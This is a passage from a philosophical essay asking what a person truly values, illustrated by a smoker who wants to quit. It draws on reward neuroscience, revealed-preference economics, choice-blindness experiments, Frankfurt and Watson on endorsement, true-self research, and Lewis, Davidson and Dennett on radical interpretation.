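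The stimulation results make it likely that orbitofrontal neurons help monkeys to choose between juices. The claim that people carry a value for everything they care about goes much further, and the evidence for it is thin. If the defenders are right about people too, the smoker's value neurons should favour the cigarette when she lights one at nine in the evening. If some candidate neurons consistently favoured abstaining while she smoked, researchers would probably conclude that they had found the wrong neurons. Once they had calibrated the signal on many choices, they might be able to use it to show that a single choice was a slip, as when someone presses the wrong button. But they could not use it to show that her smoking as a whole goes against her values, because her smoking is part of what they used to calibrate it.

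### "Wanting" and "liking"

In a footnote, Hayden and Niv concede that measuring value by choice captures only the "wanting" side of value, not the "liking", a distinction that comes from Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan. "Liking" is the pleasure reaction to a reward when it arrives, and "wanting" is the motivation that the reward, or a cue for it, triggers beforehand. Berridge puts both words in quotation marks because neither process has to be conscious.

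Berridge measures "liking" in animals by watching their faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, and human babies do much the same. He and Terry Robinson used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the striatum of some rats. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they licked their lips as much as ever when the researchers put sugar in their mouths.

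Raising dopamine increases "wanting" but not "liking". In a 2003 study by Susana Peciña, Berridge and others, mutant mice with extra dopamine between their neurons ran to a sweet reward more eagerly than ordinary mice, but their faces showed no extra pleasure when they ate it. In earlier work, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein made rats eat greedily by stimulating the lateral hypothalamus, but the rats' reactions to the taste of food became no more positive and, if anything, more negative.

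"Liking" depends on smaller sites and other transmitters. Berridge and Peciña found a spot of about a cubic millimetre in the rat's nucleus accumbens where an opioid drug makes rats lick their lips more when they taste sugar. In much of the surrounding tissue, the same drug makes rats eat more without seeming to enjoy the food more. The ventral pallidum, a nearby structure, has another such spot.

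A rat can "want" something it has only ever disliked. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a metal lever meant a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made them crave salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, though they had not yet tasted the salt while craving it.

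Rats lick and gape even after surgeons have disconnected the forebrain, so a lower part of the brain can produce these movements by itself. A sceptic could therefore say that facial reactions are a poor guide to pleasure. Berridge replies that in intact rats the reactions change with hunger and past illness, as pleasure does, whereas a simple reflex to sugar would not. This is reasonable evidence that the reactions are linked to pleasure, but it does not prove that the rats feel any.

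In 1993, Robinson and Berridge applied the distinction to addiction, proposing that repeated drug use makes the "wanting" system more sensitive to drugs and their cues, while "liking" stays the same or declines. If that is true of the smoker, she may feel a strong pull towards a cigarette that she will barely enjoy. It would then be unclear whether her "wanting" or her "liking", if either, reflects what she values.

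The case for "wanting" is that it moves her to act. But it can attach to any cue that happens to come before a reward, such as a lever or a colleague's lighter, and few people would count a lighter among her values. The case for "liking" is that enjoyment seems good for her in a way that merely being drawn to something does not. But people value many things they don't expect to enjoy, such as sitting up all night with a sick parent. Her wish to quit doesn't fit either system well, because she can want to be a non-smoker when no cue is present and the thought of it gives her no pleasure. Berridge separates "wanting" from ordinary, deliberate desires like this one, which he thinks depend more on the cortex.

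Brain anatomy therefore yields at least two accounts of her values, and a third if the deliberate desire counts. Unless she is simply torn, this supports the premise that different descriptions yield different values, although the disagreement here is within a single level. The anatomy provides no reason to rank one system above another, because being larger or more active does not make a circuit more her own.

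### When a stimulator changes what someone likes

Deep brain stimulation makes this problem practical. Surgeons place electrodes in a small region of the brain, and a battery-powered device sends electrical pulses through them while it is switched on. Doctors use the treatment for Parkinson's disease and, less often, severe obsessive-compulsive disorder.

In 2014, Mariska Mantione, Martijn Figee and Damiaan Denys described a Dutch patient, Mr B., who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for more than forty years. Surgeons implanted electrodes to stimulate his nucleus accumbens. Until then he had liked the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and some Dutch singers, though music had never mattered much to him. A few months after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash on the radio and was deeply moved. From then on he listened to almost nothing else. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went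 back to his old favourites, but his love of Johnny Cash returned when the stimulation resumed.

Mr B. was happy with the change. He felt calmer and more confident, and he called himself "Mr. B. II", a new and improved version of himself. It is difficult to tell from this which state was authentic. He clearly preferred the new version, but he seems to have thought of it as an achievement rather than as who he had been all along.

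Other patients reject the change. In 2006, Michael Schüpbach and colleagues reported on people with Parkinson's disease whose movement had improved after surgery. One complained of feeling like a machine, having lost all passion, and no longer recognising the person they had become. By medical standards, the stimulation was working for both this patient and Mr B. Measuring the current would not show whose new self was authentic, just as measuring a drug in the blood would not.

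Letting the patient decide is difficult because Mr B. gave his verdict as Mr B. II, and the stimulation may have affected that verdict as well as his taste in music. One response is to ask the patient with the stimulator off. Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a man of 62, also in the Netherlands, who could move with stimulation but was manic and ran up debts. Without it he was lucid but bedridden. His doctors switched it off and asked him, and he chose to have it on, although that meant living in a psychiatric ward. He may have chosen movement and put up with the mania. His doctors relied on his lucid answer because they judged him competent to decide. That judgment depended on how he understood and reasoned about his situation, which they could not have learned from the position of an electrode.

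### How values might form in the brain

A defender of anatomy could reply that the organisation of the whole brain fixes a person's values, rather than a few circuits for pleasure and craving. Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, has proposed such an account, though he calls it speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

According to Millidge, most of the cortex learns by predicting what will come next, and so builds a model of the world that includes other people and what they say. The basal ganglia, deep structures that include the striatum, learn by trial and error which actions lead to basic rewards such as food. These rewards give a starving person plenty of guidance, but much less to someone with a full fridge, who turns instead to asking what one *should* do. Her answer comes mostly from her culture, because she has spent years hearing people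 praise some things and condemn others.

A child first learns the concept of fairness much as she learns other concepts. She then learns to associate it with approval, and since the cortex can influence the cells that release dopamine, acting fairly can become rewarding in itself. Over time she also acquires habits of thinking about whether things are fair. According to Millidge, her value consists of the concept, the reward she attaches to it, and the habits. He explains that people act against values they sincerely profess because these three parts can diverge.

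The smoker fits this account fairly well. She has learned to think of quitting as sensible and admirable, nicotine has trained her to reach for a cigarette, and after dinner she does it without thinking. Millidge thinks values are no more likely to have a precise mathematical form than the concept of a chair is, and that philosophers who look for a coherent system in them will fail.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain produces motivation, agrees that people's more sophisticated values belong to the cortex. He argues that the older, subcortical systems are too simple to represent them. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, can respond to a small, dark, scuttling shape because evolution can build in a template for it. There is no such template for fairness. Each person learns the concept, which becomes one of millions of entries in her model of the world, and her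 genes cannot specify in advance which entry it will be. The subcortical systems can make pain unpleasant and generate fear or guilt, but they cannot assign value to fairness as such.

Unlike Millidge, Byrnes doubts that words are especially important, since people can value things they struggle to express. Millidge has replied that by "linguistic" he mainly means abstract concepts in the cortex, which language shapes. Byrnes also puts the desire to impress one's friends in the same category as hunger, so having plenty to eat would leave a person with less freedom than Millidge suggests.

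Even if both are right that values such as fairness are cortical, the values of other parts of the brain may still count. Byrnes identifies with his cortex and says he doesn't much care about the desires of the rest of his brain, but he describes this as a normative assumption, meaning a decision about which values to go by. Suppose a man sincerely wants the world to contain as much cheesecake as possible, because he feels unsafe and some part of his brain has come to associate cheesecake with safety. He would be disappointed if he got his wish. One could say that he valued cheesecake and was wrong about its effects, or that he valued safety all along. A complete map of his brain would show the association, which is consistent with both descriptions.

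Both accounts also use psychological terms to say what the circuits are for. In the cortex, fairness is a pattern of connections. To identify that pattern as fairness, rather than politeness or fear of getting caught, a neuroscientist would have to see how it relates to the person's reasoning and to the situations in which she uses it.

### What a thermostat wants

Some of those situations are outside the head, and a thermostat shows why this matters. Suppose it contains a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes and closes a switch when the room gets cold. The switch keeps the room from getting too cold if it turns on a heater, but makes a cold room colder if it is connected to an air conditioner instead. The strip and switch are the same in both cases, so someone who examined only the inside of the thermostat could not tell whether its function was to warm the room or cool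 it.

The same may be true of people. An observer who had met only people with electrodes permanently stimulating their pleasure circuits might conclude that humans value certain states of their own brains, while one who had met only hunter-gatherers might say that humans value nutritious food and healthy children. Yet the two groups could have been born with practically identical brains. If what a desire is about depends on what the brain is connected to, even a perfect map of the smoker's neurons would leave out part of what she wants.

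June Ku, who has proposed a formal way of deriving a person's values from her brain, thinks this objection underestimates what goes on inside the head. She accepts that the simplest systems with anything like beliefs and desires refer only to their own sensory states, but thinks a more sophisticated system can refer to outside things because of how it reasons. If it treats its sensations as effects of hidden causes and works out what would happen if those causes changed, the best explanation of its reasoning is that it is thinking about "the cause of these sensations" and not only about the sensations. Ku applies this to desires as well as beliefs.

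The smoker reasons like this all the time. If a friend hands her a convincing fake cigarette, she soon notices that something is missing and looks for a real one. She knows that a photograph of a clear lung scan would not make her lungs clear. Her wish to be healthy is therefore about her lungs, and an anatomist could in principle discover this from how she thinks. The thermostat does not reason this way, so its insides, unsurprisingly, do not determine what its goal is.

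Ku also separates what a thought refers to from how it picks that thing out. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may refer to the same animals, yet they differ in meaning. Each meaning works like a rule that gives what the phrase would refer to, for any way the world might be. The rule can be in the head even though the animals are not. When the smoker thinks of "the house I grew up in", her brain can determine what would count as that house, but which house it is depends on the world.

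This is a good answer to the thermostat example, but it depends on the claim that one interpretation of her brain is a *better explanation* than another, and which explanation is better depends on who is using it. A being that knew the position of every particle in her head and could calculate what each would do next would predict her behaviour perfectly without mentioning lungs, houses or desires, so it would have no use for Ku's explanation. A friend who has only the evening to work out whether she will smoke tonight would find Ku's explanation far more useful than a description of the particles.

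## Values in everyday talk: choices, statements and endorsement

A friend has several ways to find out what the smoker values without examining her blood or brain. He can watch what she does when there is a packet of cigarettes on the table, ask her, or try to work out which of her wishes she endorses. People use all three methods every day without seeing any conflict between them. But the methods can give different answers about the same person on the same evening, so the psychological level contains several descriptions of her values.

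### What her choices show

Economists have the most exact version of the idea that people's values show in what they do. In the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson began to develop in 1938, someone who picks x when she could have had y reveals that she prefers x to y. If her choices are consistent enough, an economist can rank all her options and give each one a number, its utility, so that she always picks the available option with the highest number. Consistency requires, among other things, that taking away an option she didn't choose doesn't change what she picks from the rest. The numbers only summarise her choices and don't measure pleasure.

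By this standard, a smoker who lights a cigarette she could have left in the packet prefers smoking it. If she never acts on her wish to quit, the wish does not affect her ranking.

The Princeton economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict version of this approach in "The Case for Mindless Economics". According to Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer hold that economists should test their theories only against evidence about choices, and that an economic theory has no content beyond what it implies about choices. On this view, two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory, even if they describe people's mental processes differently.

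Gul and Pesendorfer's main reason is that different sciences address different questions. In a passage that Econlib (2006) quotes, they suppose that drug addicts turn out to choose consistently, as if maximising a utility function. Nobody would conclude that addicts have no limbic system, because brain science makes no claim about whether choices are consistent. They think it equally absurd to use brain science to refute economics. The reply at Econlib is that this argument works better against neuroscience than against psychology, because economists and psychologists both make claims about, for example, how likely people think events are, and so can contradict each other.

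Gul and Pesendorfer also object to judging how well off people are by anything except their choices. According to their slides for *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, neuroeconomists hold that behaviour and "true utility" are distinct. In a passage that appears in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), they call such welfare analysis "a form of social activism" because it recommends that someone change her preferences or that somebody else intervene. On this view, an economist who told the smoker she would be happier without cigarettes would be engaging in activism. The 2015 post replies that relying on choices is also a value judgement, because somebody still has to decide how to weigh one person's choices against another's.

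Gul and Pesendorfer's approach can represent inner conflict, and they showed how in a 2001 model of temptation. People choose between options, but they also choose which options to have later, as when a smoker throws away a packet so that it won't be there after dinner. The model gives a value U to each set of options A:

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), where x and y range over the options in A

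Here u reflects how she would rank the options if she could commit herself in advance, and v measures how tempting each one is. Suppose an evening without a cigarette has u = 5 and v = 0, while smoking has u = 0 and v = 7. If there are no cigarettes in the house, her evening is worth 5. If there is a packet on the table, u + v is 7 for smoking and 5 for abstaining, so she smokes, and the evening is worth 7 − 7 = 0. She would therefore rather have no cigarettes in the house. If smoking were less tempting, with v = 3, she would resist, but the evening would be worth only 5 − 3 = 2 because resisting takes effort.

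An economist could therefore detect her conflict without asking her anything. But the model contains two rankings, and their sum determines what she does when the packet is there. Her choices don't show which of the three is what she *values*. Gul and Pesendorfer can leave that question open because they use the numbers only to represent behaviour, but it is the question her friend wanted answered.

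Dietrich and List argue that preferences are mental states, and that choices are evidence for them. Archaeologists use broken pots as evidence for theories about the people who used them. Similarly, even if choices were the only evidence economists had, it would not follow that preferences are just choices. Dietrich and List also argue that scientists normally accept, at least provisionally, that whatever their best theories posit exists, which is why physicists believe in electrons. The best theories of decision-making include states that play the role of preferences and beliefs. Playing that role is at least a sign of being a mental state, so economists should treat preferences as real unless they have reason to doubt those theories.

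Dietrich and List use an example of Amartya Sen's to show why this matters in practice. A man who takes the larger apple at home goes to a dinner party. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, he takes the medium one. If the large apple is gone, he takes the small one. Removing an option he hadn't chosen changes his choice, so no ranking of the apples fits his behaviour. But he isn't being irrational. He may be following a rule of politeness, or he may want his host to think well of him, and both explanations predict the same choices. His host could ask him which is right, or see what he does in other situations.

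The same problem arises with beliefs. One person smokes because she thinks another year of it will do her no harm, while another knows the risk and doesn't much mind. They may smoke the same amount but value their health very differently. The 2015 post gives a parallel from finance, where an asset's price depends on both what investors want and what they expect, so prices alone cannot separate the two. Schipper's *How mindless is standard economics really?* (2009) argues that standard economics already relies on evidence other than choices, because no choice procedure can reveal some parts of its content.

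This is a convincing case against the claim that preferences are only patterns of choice, but it gives less support to the idea that each person has a single ranking for her choices to reveal. The smoker's preferences could be real even if they don't form a single ranking. Dietrich and List accept that economic models simplify the mental states they describe, and they reject the assumption that people must always be maximising one thing.

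### What she says

If choices are only evidence of her values, her friend could also ask her what they are. She has access to much that he lacks, including what she was thinking when she reached for the packet. But people can be confidently wrong about their own choices.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some trials he asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. For three of the fifteen pairs each participant saw, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each photograph and used a conjuring trick to hand over the face the participant had not chosen.

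Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. The total was at most 26% after adding cases where they said afterwards that they had noticed something. They noticed switches more often when they could look for as long as they liked, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

Participants who missed a switch usually explained a choice they had not made. Raters who didn't know which faces had been switched found the explanations for those faces just as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest. Some explanations mentioned features that only the wrong face had, so those features could not have been the reason for the original choice. A few instead mentioned features that only the chosen face had, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the switched photograph. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. Johansson told the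 BPS Research Digest that interviews ruled out that participants had noticed the switch and been too embarrassed to say so.

The same group later had shoppers taste pairs of jams and smell pairs of teas, and secretly swapped the contents of the jars. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall. Even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half. In 2012, the researchers gave people a questionnaire on moral opinions and secretly reversed the meaning of some statements people had already rated. About two-thirds accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked.

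These results don't show that people have no values until somebody asks. Most people have little at stake when judging which of two strangers is prettier, and they can have a real preference and barely remember it. Johansson and colleagues say they don't doubt that people can form detailed intentions, and they draw no conclusion about what causes the effect. The results from the moral questionnaire are more worrying, but respondents had probably never thought about some of the questions before.

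The smoker has told her friends for years that she wants to quit, so a trick with a questionnaire is unlikely to convince her that she said the opposite. Choice blindness gives much more reason to doubt her explanations of her behavior than her statement that she wants to quit. If she says she smoked tonight because work was stressful, she may, like the participants, be finding a plausible reason for something she has already done.

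Her statements also conflict, even when they are all sincere. She may say "I'm dying for one" at nine and "I really must stop" at ten. To find out which she means more, her friend needs to know how she herself regards the two wishes, because how often she says each is a poor guide.

### Which of her wishes she stands by

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) is the classic attempt to say which desires are a person's own. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, which are desires for a particular desire to be the one that moves us to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for their drug, to understand them better, without ever wanting the craving to make him take it. He has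 a second-order desire to feel the craving but no second-order volition for it to move him to act.

Frankfurt then describes two addicts. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to stay off it, and he wants to act on the second desire. When he takes the drug anyway, he can fairly say that the force that moved him was not his own. The willing addict is just as dependent but doesn't want to change, and if his craving started to fade he would try to bring it back. If the two took the same doses at the same times, their choices would reveal the same preference for the drug, but only the willing addict endorses that preference.

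On Frankfurt's account, the smoker who is cross with herself after every cigarette is an unwilling addict, and her wish to quit, rather than her desire to smoke, shows what she values. Her friends already thought something close to this. The account also explains why they would feel differently about a man who smokes twenty cigarettes a day and doesn't intend to stop.

In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it is hard to see why it should have more authority than the desires it is about. Suppose the smoker wants her desire to quit to prevail mainly because her colleagues sneer at smokers. She may resent caring what they think, and regard this second-order desire as the one that isn't really hers. One could appeal to a third-order desire to say which of these desires is hers, but the same question arises about that one, and there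 is no obvious place to stop.

Frankfurt had anticipated this problem. In the 1971 paper, he suggested that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no further question remains. Watson thought this was arbitrary, because it doesn't explain what gives the commitment the authority to end the questioning. In 1987, Frankfurt replied with a comparison to arithmetic. Someone who adds up a column of figures can check the sum, then check her checking, and so on for ever, but she can reasonably stop once she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. Similarly, a person can commit herself to a desire without reservation when she believes that more reflection would not change her mind.

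This explains well why she needn't keep reflecting forever. But a sum has a correct answer regardless of how confident she is, and it isn't clear what would make her identification with a desire correct. Mr B., for example, was wholehearted about his new self, but his brain stimulator may have been the reason.

Watson instead distinguished what a person values from what she desires. On his account, she values what she would judge worth pursuing in a cool and honest moment. Her desires may be stronger or weaker than that judgement warrants, or have no connection with it. For example, a mother bathing a screaming baby may feel a sudden urge to drown it but see nothing at all worthwhile in doing so.

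The smoker's craving differs somewhat from the mother's urge, because the smoker may see some value in ten minutes outside with a friend and a cigarette, though much less than in her health. She then values smoking a little and desires it a great deal. Watson later conceded that people can fully embrace doing something they don't judge best. Someone may stay at a party until four in the morning while thinking that it would be better to go home, without feeling alienated from her wish to stay. So desire, judgement and wholehearted endorsement can all differ, even in a person who has thought about the matter.

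### The observer's morals

Non-philosophers also distinguish what someone really values from what merely moves him, and psychologists have tested how they do it. Joshua Knobe, who works in both philosophy and psychology, wrote about Mark Pierpont, an evangelical Christian who urged gay people to change while struggling with his own attraction to men. According to Practical Ethics, Knobe reported that members of the public tended to find Pierpont's real self in his attraction to men, whereas most philosophers have located a person's real self in his considered commitments. In The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), Noah Millman gives a third answer, that for Pierpont himself the real Pierpont was the one in conflict.

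Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked people to imagine a man, different from them in almost every way, whose behaviour had changed, such as a deadbeat father who became a devoted one, or the reverse. Participants then said whether the new behaviour reflected his "true self", meaning the deepest part of his being, or his "surface self", meaning things he had learned from society or other people. They were more likely to choose the true self when the change was for the better. A further study used changes that liberals and conservatives evaluate differently. Liberals tended to attribute the change to the true self when the man became more liberal, and conservatives when he became more conservative.

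The original studies were small, with 130 and 201 participants, but their results held up when Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated both with 803 Americans in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*. They measured effects by partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor explains once other factors are set aside. The effect of whether a change was good or bad fell from 0.39 to 0.20, which is still large. The effect of whether the change matched the participant's politics rose from 0.04 to 0.35. Lee and Feldman could not fully reproduce the original statistics for the political study, so their own figure is probably the better guide. They also found that people saw somewhat more of the true self in changes they thought fitted social norms, but these correlations were mostly weak, at no more than 0.30.

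In the five experiments of *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (2014), the belief in a good true self also affected what people thought an agent valued, whether he was happy and whether he had shown weakness of will. So if the smoker's friends thought that smoking was admirable and quitting was cowardly, they might say that deep down she loves to smoke, and that her attempts to quit show a weakness for respectability.

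De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues (2017), in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures*, found belief in a morally good true self among participants in Colombia, Russia and Singapore as well as the United States, and also among people with a low opinion of humanity in general. Four countries are not many, and three commentators, to whom Strohminger responded in *'True self' Journal Club*, had raised doubts about whether the idea of a true self generalises across cultures.

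The experiments are compatible with at least three readings of talk about someone's real values. The first is that such talk reports nothing about her and only expresses the speaker's morals. The second is that there is a fact about what she values, but the observer's morals distort his view of it, much as a parent's affection might distort her view of her son's singing. De Freitas and colleagues call the tendency a bias, which suggests something like this second reading. The third is Knobe's. In a passage quoted by The Dish, he says the ordinary idea of a true self involves "a judgment about what sorts of lives are really worth living". If he is right, a liberal and a conservative who disagree about a man's true self could agree on everything about his psychology, and learning more about him need not end their disagreement.

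A good way to decide between these readings would be to test observers who know the person well. The participants had only a brief description of a stranger, so they had to fill in the rest, and a liberal might reasonably guess that a stranger who became more liberal had thought it through. The bias reading would look better if their disagreement disappeared once they knew the man's history, hopes and regrets, and Knobe's would look better if it persisted. People in several countries share the tendency, but that doesn't favor either reading, since a bias can be as widespread as a concept.

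A friend's remark that the smoker *really* wants to quit is weaker evidence than it seems. It draws on years of knowing her, but it may also draw on his opinion of cigarettes. Her own judgment may have the same problem. If she thinks smoking is a dirty habit, she has a reason to identify her true self with the desire to quit, whether or not most of her motivation favors quitting.

### When paying too little is a mistake

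Saying what someone values also determines which of her actions count as mistakes. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, a second group 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The amount per bird fell from 4 cents in the first group to less than a twentieth of a cent in the third.

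Psychologists call this scope neglect and usually class it as a bias. It looks like one if people were trying to save as many birds as possible for their money. But if they wanted the satisfaction of having done something for wildlife, that may be much the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, and it may be worth about $80 to them. In that case they made no mistake. The survey also told people that 2,000 birds were much less than 1% of the population and 200,000 about 2%. Someone who cares whether the species survives, and not how many individual birds die, could sensibly regard both numbers as small.

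The averages fit all these descriptions, and nobody contradicted herself, since each group saw only one number. The answers were also statements about hypothetical payments, so they don't reveal preferences in the economist's sense. Real donations with the same pattern would fit the satisfaction description at least as well as the bird-saving one. If asked what they had wanted, though, most respondents would probably say they wanted to save birds, and few would say they were buying a pleasant feeling.

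Endorsement gives the clearest support for calling it a mistake to offer the same amount for a small number of birds as for a large one. When researchers ask the same person about both numbers, she usually offers more for the larger, and someone who learns that she offered the same for both may well want to change her answer. This suggests that she cares about the number of birds and had failed to take it into account, but only if her second, more reflective answer has more authority than her first. Watson challenged that assumption in Frankfurt's work.

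We can describe what someone wants in so much detail that nothing they do counts as a mistake. A respondent could want to give $80 to birds when a question mentions one number, and the same amount when it mentions another. A smoker could want a cigarette at nine on Tuesday evening and want to be cross with herself about it at ten. On that description, she gets what she wants both times and has nothing to regret.

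## Rules for getting from physical facts to beliefs and desires

A description on which the smoker has nothing to regret fits everything she does, but hardly anyone would accept it. To rule it out, we need a rule for working out a person's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about her. Philosophers call the search for such a rule radical interpretation. The search bears on the argument against true values, whose first premise is that nobody can ascribe values to a person except under some description. That premise would be false if a rule could get from the physical facts to her desires without our first choosing how to describe her.

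### Lewis and Karl

David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) poses the problem with an imaginary man called Karl. Suppose we know everything about Karl as a physical system, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the mass and charge of every particle in him, his physical history, and how all these depend on one another, but don't yet know anything about what he believes, wants or means by his words. Lewis asks how the physical facts make it true that Karl has one set of beliefs and desires rather than another, not how an investigator could find out which set he has.

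Lewis assumes that two physically identical Karls could not differ in their attitudes, which is supervenience again. He then adds six constraints on those attitudes, two of which matter most for values.

The rationalisation principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what his body does. If his arm goes up, his beliefs and desires should make that a good thing to happen. Lewis states this in terms of decision theory. Of the things Karl could do, the one he does should have the highest expected utility. To calculate an action's expected utility, we multiply the value he places on each possible outcome by how likely he thinks it is, and add up the results.

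Under the principle of charity, the interpreter should assign Karl roughly the beliefs and desires that the interpreter thinks he ought to have, given the life he has led. A single way of learning from experience should lead from the interpreter's life to the interpreter's beliefs and from Karl's life to Karl's beliefs. A single set of basic values should likewise account for the desires of each, given what each believes. The match is only approximate, because training can change basic values too; Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel.

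The other four constraints concern language. They require, for example, that Karl normally tries to speak truly, and that his beliefs are the same whether he states them in his language or we state them in ours.

All six rules are supposed to be common sense. Lewis excludes specialist scientific findings because a definition that relied on dopamine, for example, would no longer be a definition of desire. So although he starts from physics, he works out Karl's desires using a theory of persons that is already psychological. He could therefore accept the first premise of the argument against true values but deny that it counts against them. We do ascribe desires under a psychological description, but in his view we don't choose it from among rival descriptions, because having desires consists in fitting it.

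Lewis expects some cases to have no exact answer. The desires of a compulsive thief may be so confused that no interpretation satisfies every constraint and several compromises do equally well. The smoker may be a similar case, because a preference for cigarettes easily explains why she smokes, while a preference for quitting easily explains why she throws packets away. But Lewis refuses to believe that two conflicting interpretations could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

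Lewis later decided that facts about Karl alone were not enough to determine his beliefs and desires. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he gives the example of a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494. In one defective machine, the same state has different effects. We would still say the machine is storing that number, because of what the state does in other calculators of the same model. Similarly, Karl may want fame because he is in a state that works as a desire for fame in most people, even if it doesn't work that way in him. To interpret him, we must therefore decide what kind of creature he is, and Lewis admits this may not always have a clear answer.

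### Charity without laws

Lewis borrowed the idea of charity from Donald Davidson, who was working on a narrower problem. Davidson supposed that an interpreter already knows which sentences a speaker accepts, and asked how to work out both what the sentences mean and what the speaker believes. If a man assents to a sentence whenever it rains, the sentence may mean that it is raining, but only if he can tell when it is. The interpreter has to assume something about the man's beliefs to find out what he means, so Davidson assumes that he is mostly right. In a passage from "Mental Events" (1970) that Lewis quotes, Davidson aims to interpret the speaker as consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

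Davidson thought interpreters have to be charitable, because if someone's beliefs made no sense by our standards, we would have no grounds for saying that he had beliefs at all. Colin McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objected that this proves too much. If interpretation guaranteed that people were mostly right, we could not even raise the sceptical worry that we might be wrong about the whole external world. One could raise a similar doubt about values. A man who grew up in a cult may want very little that is worth wanting, and a good interpreter should not describe him as a lover of the good. Lewis's allowance for training fits his case better than Davidson's phrase does.

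In the same essay, Davidson argued that no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. A strict law has no exceptions or qualifications such as "other things being equal". Suppose researchers found the same brain state in everyone they met who wanted to quit smoking, and proposed a law that anyone in that state wants to quit. Then they meet a man in that state who buys cigarettes by the carton, laughs at people who quit, and sees no point in stopping. They would reject the law rather than insist that he wants to quit. Whether someone has a desire depends on how well it would fit with everything else he thinks and does. Davidson held that nothing in physics corresponds to this requirement that a person's thoughts and actions make sense together.

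Davidson accepted rough generalisations, such as that smokers who go without nicotine tend to crave it. He also thought that mental events are physical events, but he ruled out exceptionless rules for translating brain states into values. Lewis was more optimistic and thought that one could state the mental facts in the language of physics, broadly understood. A follower of Lewis could say that the demand for good sense is part of the role that defines a desire. A full account of what a brain state does in people would then show whether it was ever the wish to quit.

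### Dennett's Martians

Daniel Dennett approached the question through prediction, distinguishing three stances that someone could take towards, for example, a chess computer. From the physical stance, she would predict its next move from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics. From the design stance, she would assume that it works as its designers intended, so she could predict what a key does without knowing any electronics. From the intentional stance, she would treat it as knowing the rules and wanting to win, and predict that it will make a good move. The intentional stance fails if the program is faulty, but against a strong program it may be the only one she has time to use.

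According to Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways we can predict reliably and in detail from the intentional stance. In "True Believers" (1981), he responds to the worry that this makes desires a mere convenience for people too slow to do the physics by imagining Martians who can do it. One of them competes with a human to predict what will happen after a Mrs Gardner answers the phone. Her husband tells her he is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating the paths of an enormous number of particles, and cannot understand how the human did it with so little information.

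The Martians could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords will move as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. But he could have dialled with a different finger or phrased the order differently, with the same effect on the market. Dennett says that Martians who didn't see this would have missed a real pattern, even though they were right about every particle. Similarly, the smoker may refuse by shaking her head, saying "no thanks" or crossing the road to avoid a tobacconist. These movements have little in common physically, but a friend who knows she is trying to quit could expect any of them.

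This is a good reason to think that desires are more than a convenience, although how much more depends on what makes a pattern real, which Dennett discussed in "Real Patterns" (1991). It is a much weaker reason to think that each person has just one correct set of desires, because several sets of beliefs and desires might equally well capture the pattern that the Martians' particle-by-particle description leaves out.

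### A smoker who wants to crave

Suppose the smoker lights a cigarette at nine. On the ordinary interpretation, she wants her craving to fade, which has a value of 10 for her, while its lasting has a value of 0. She thinks the craving has a 90% chance of fading if she smokes and a 10% chance if she doesn't. The expected utilities are:

smoking = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

not smoking = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

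On a perverse interpretation, she wants the craving to *last*, and values its lasting at 10 and its fading at 0. She also thinks it has a 90% chance of lasting if she smokes and a 10% chance if she doesn't. The sums are the same, so smoking is just as rational for her. With similar changes to her beliefs about nicotine gum and patches, this interpretation will also explain when she uses those.

In a review of *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Pautz gives the example of a woman who dodges a rock. We assume that she wanted to avoid being hit, but she might have wanted the rock to hit her, believed it was flying away from her, and thought that moving would magically make it turn round.

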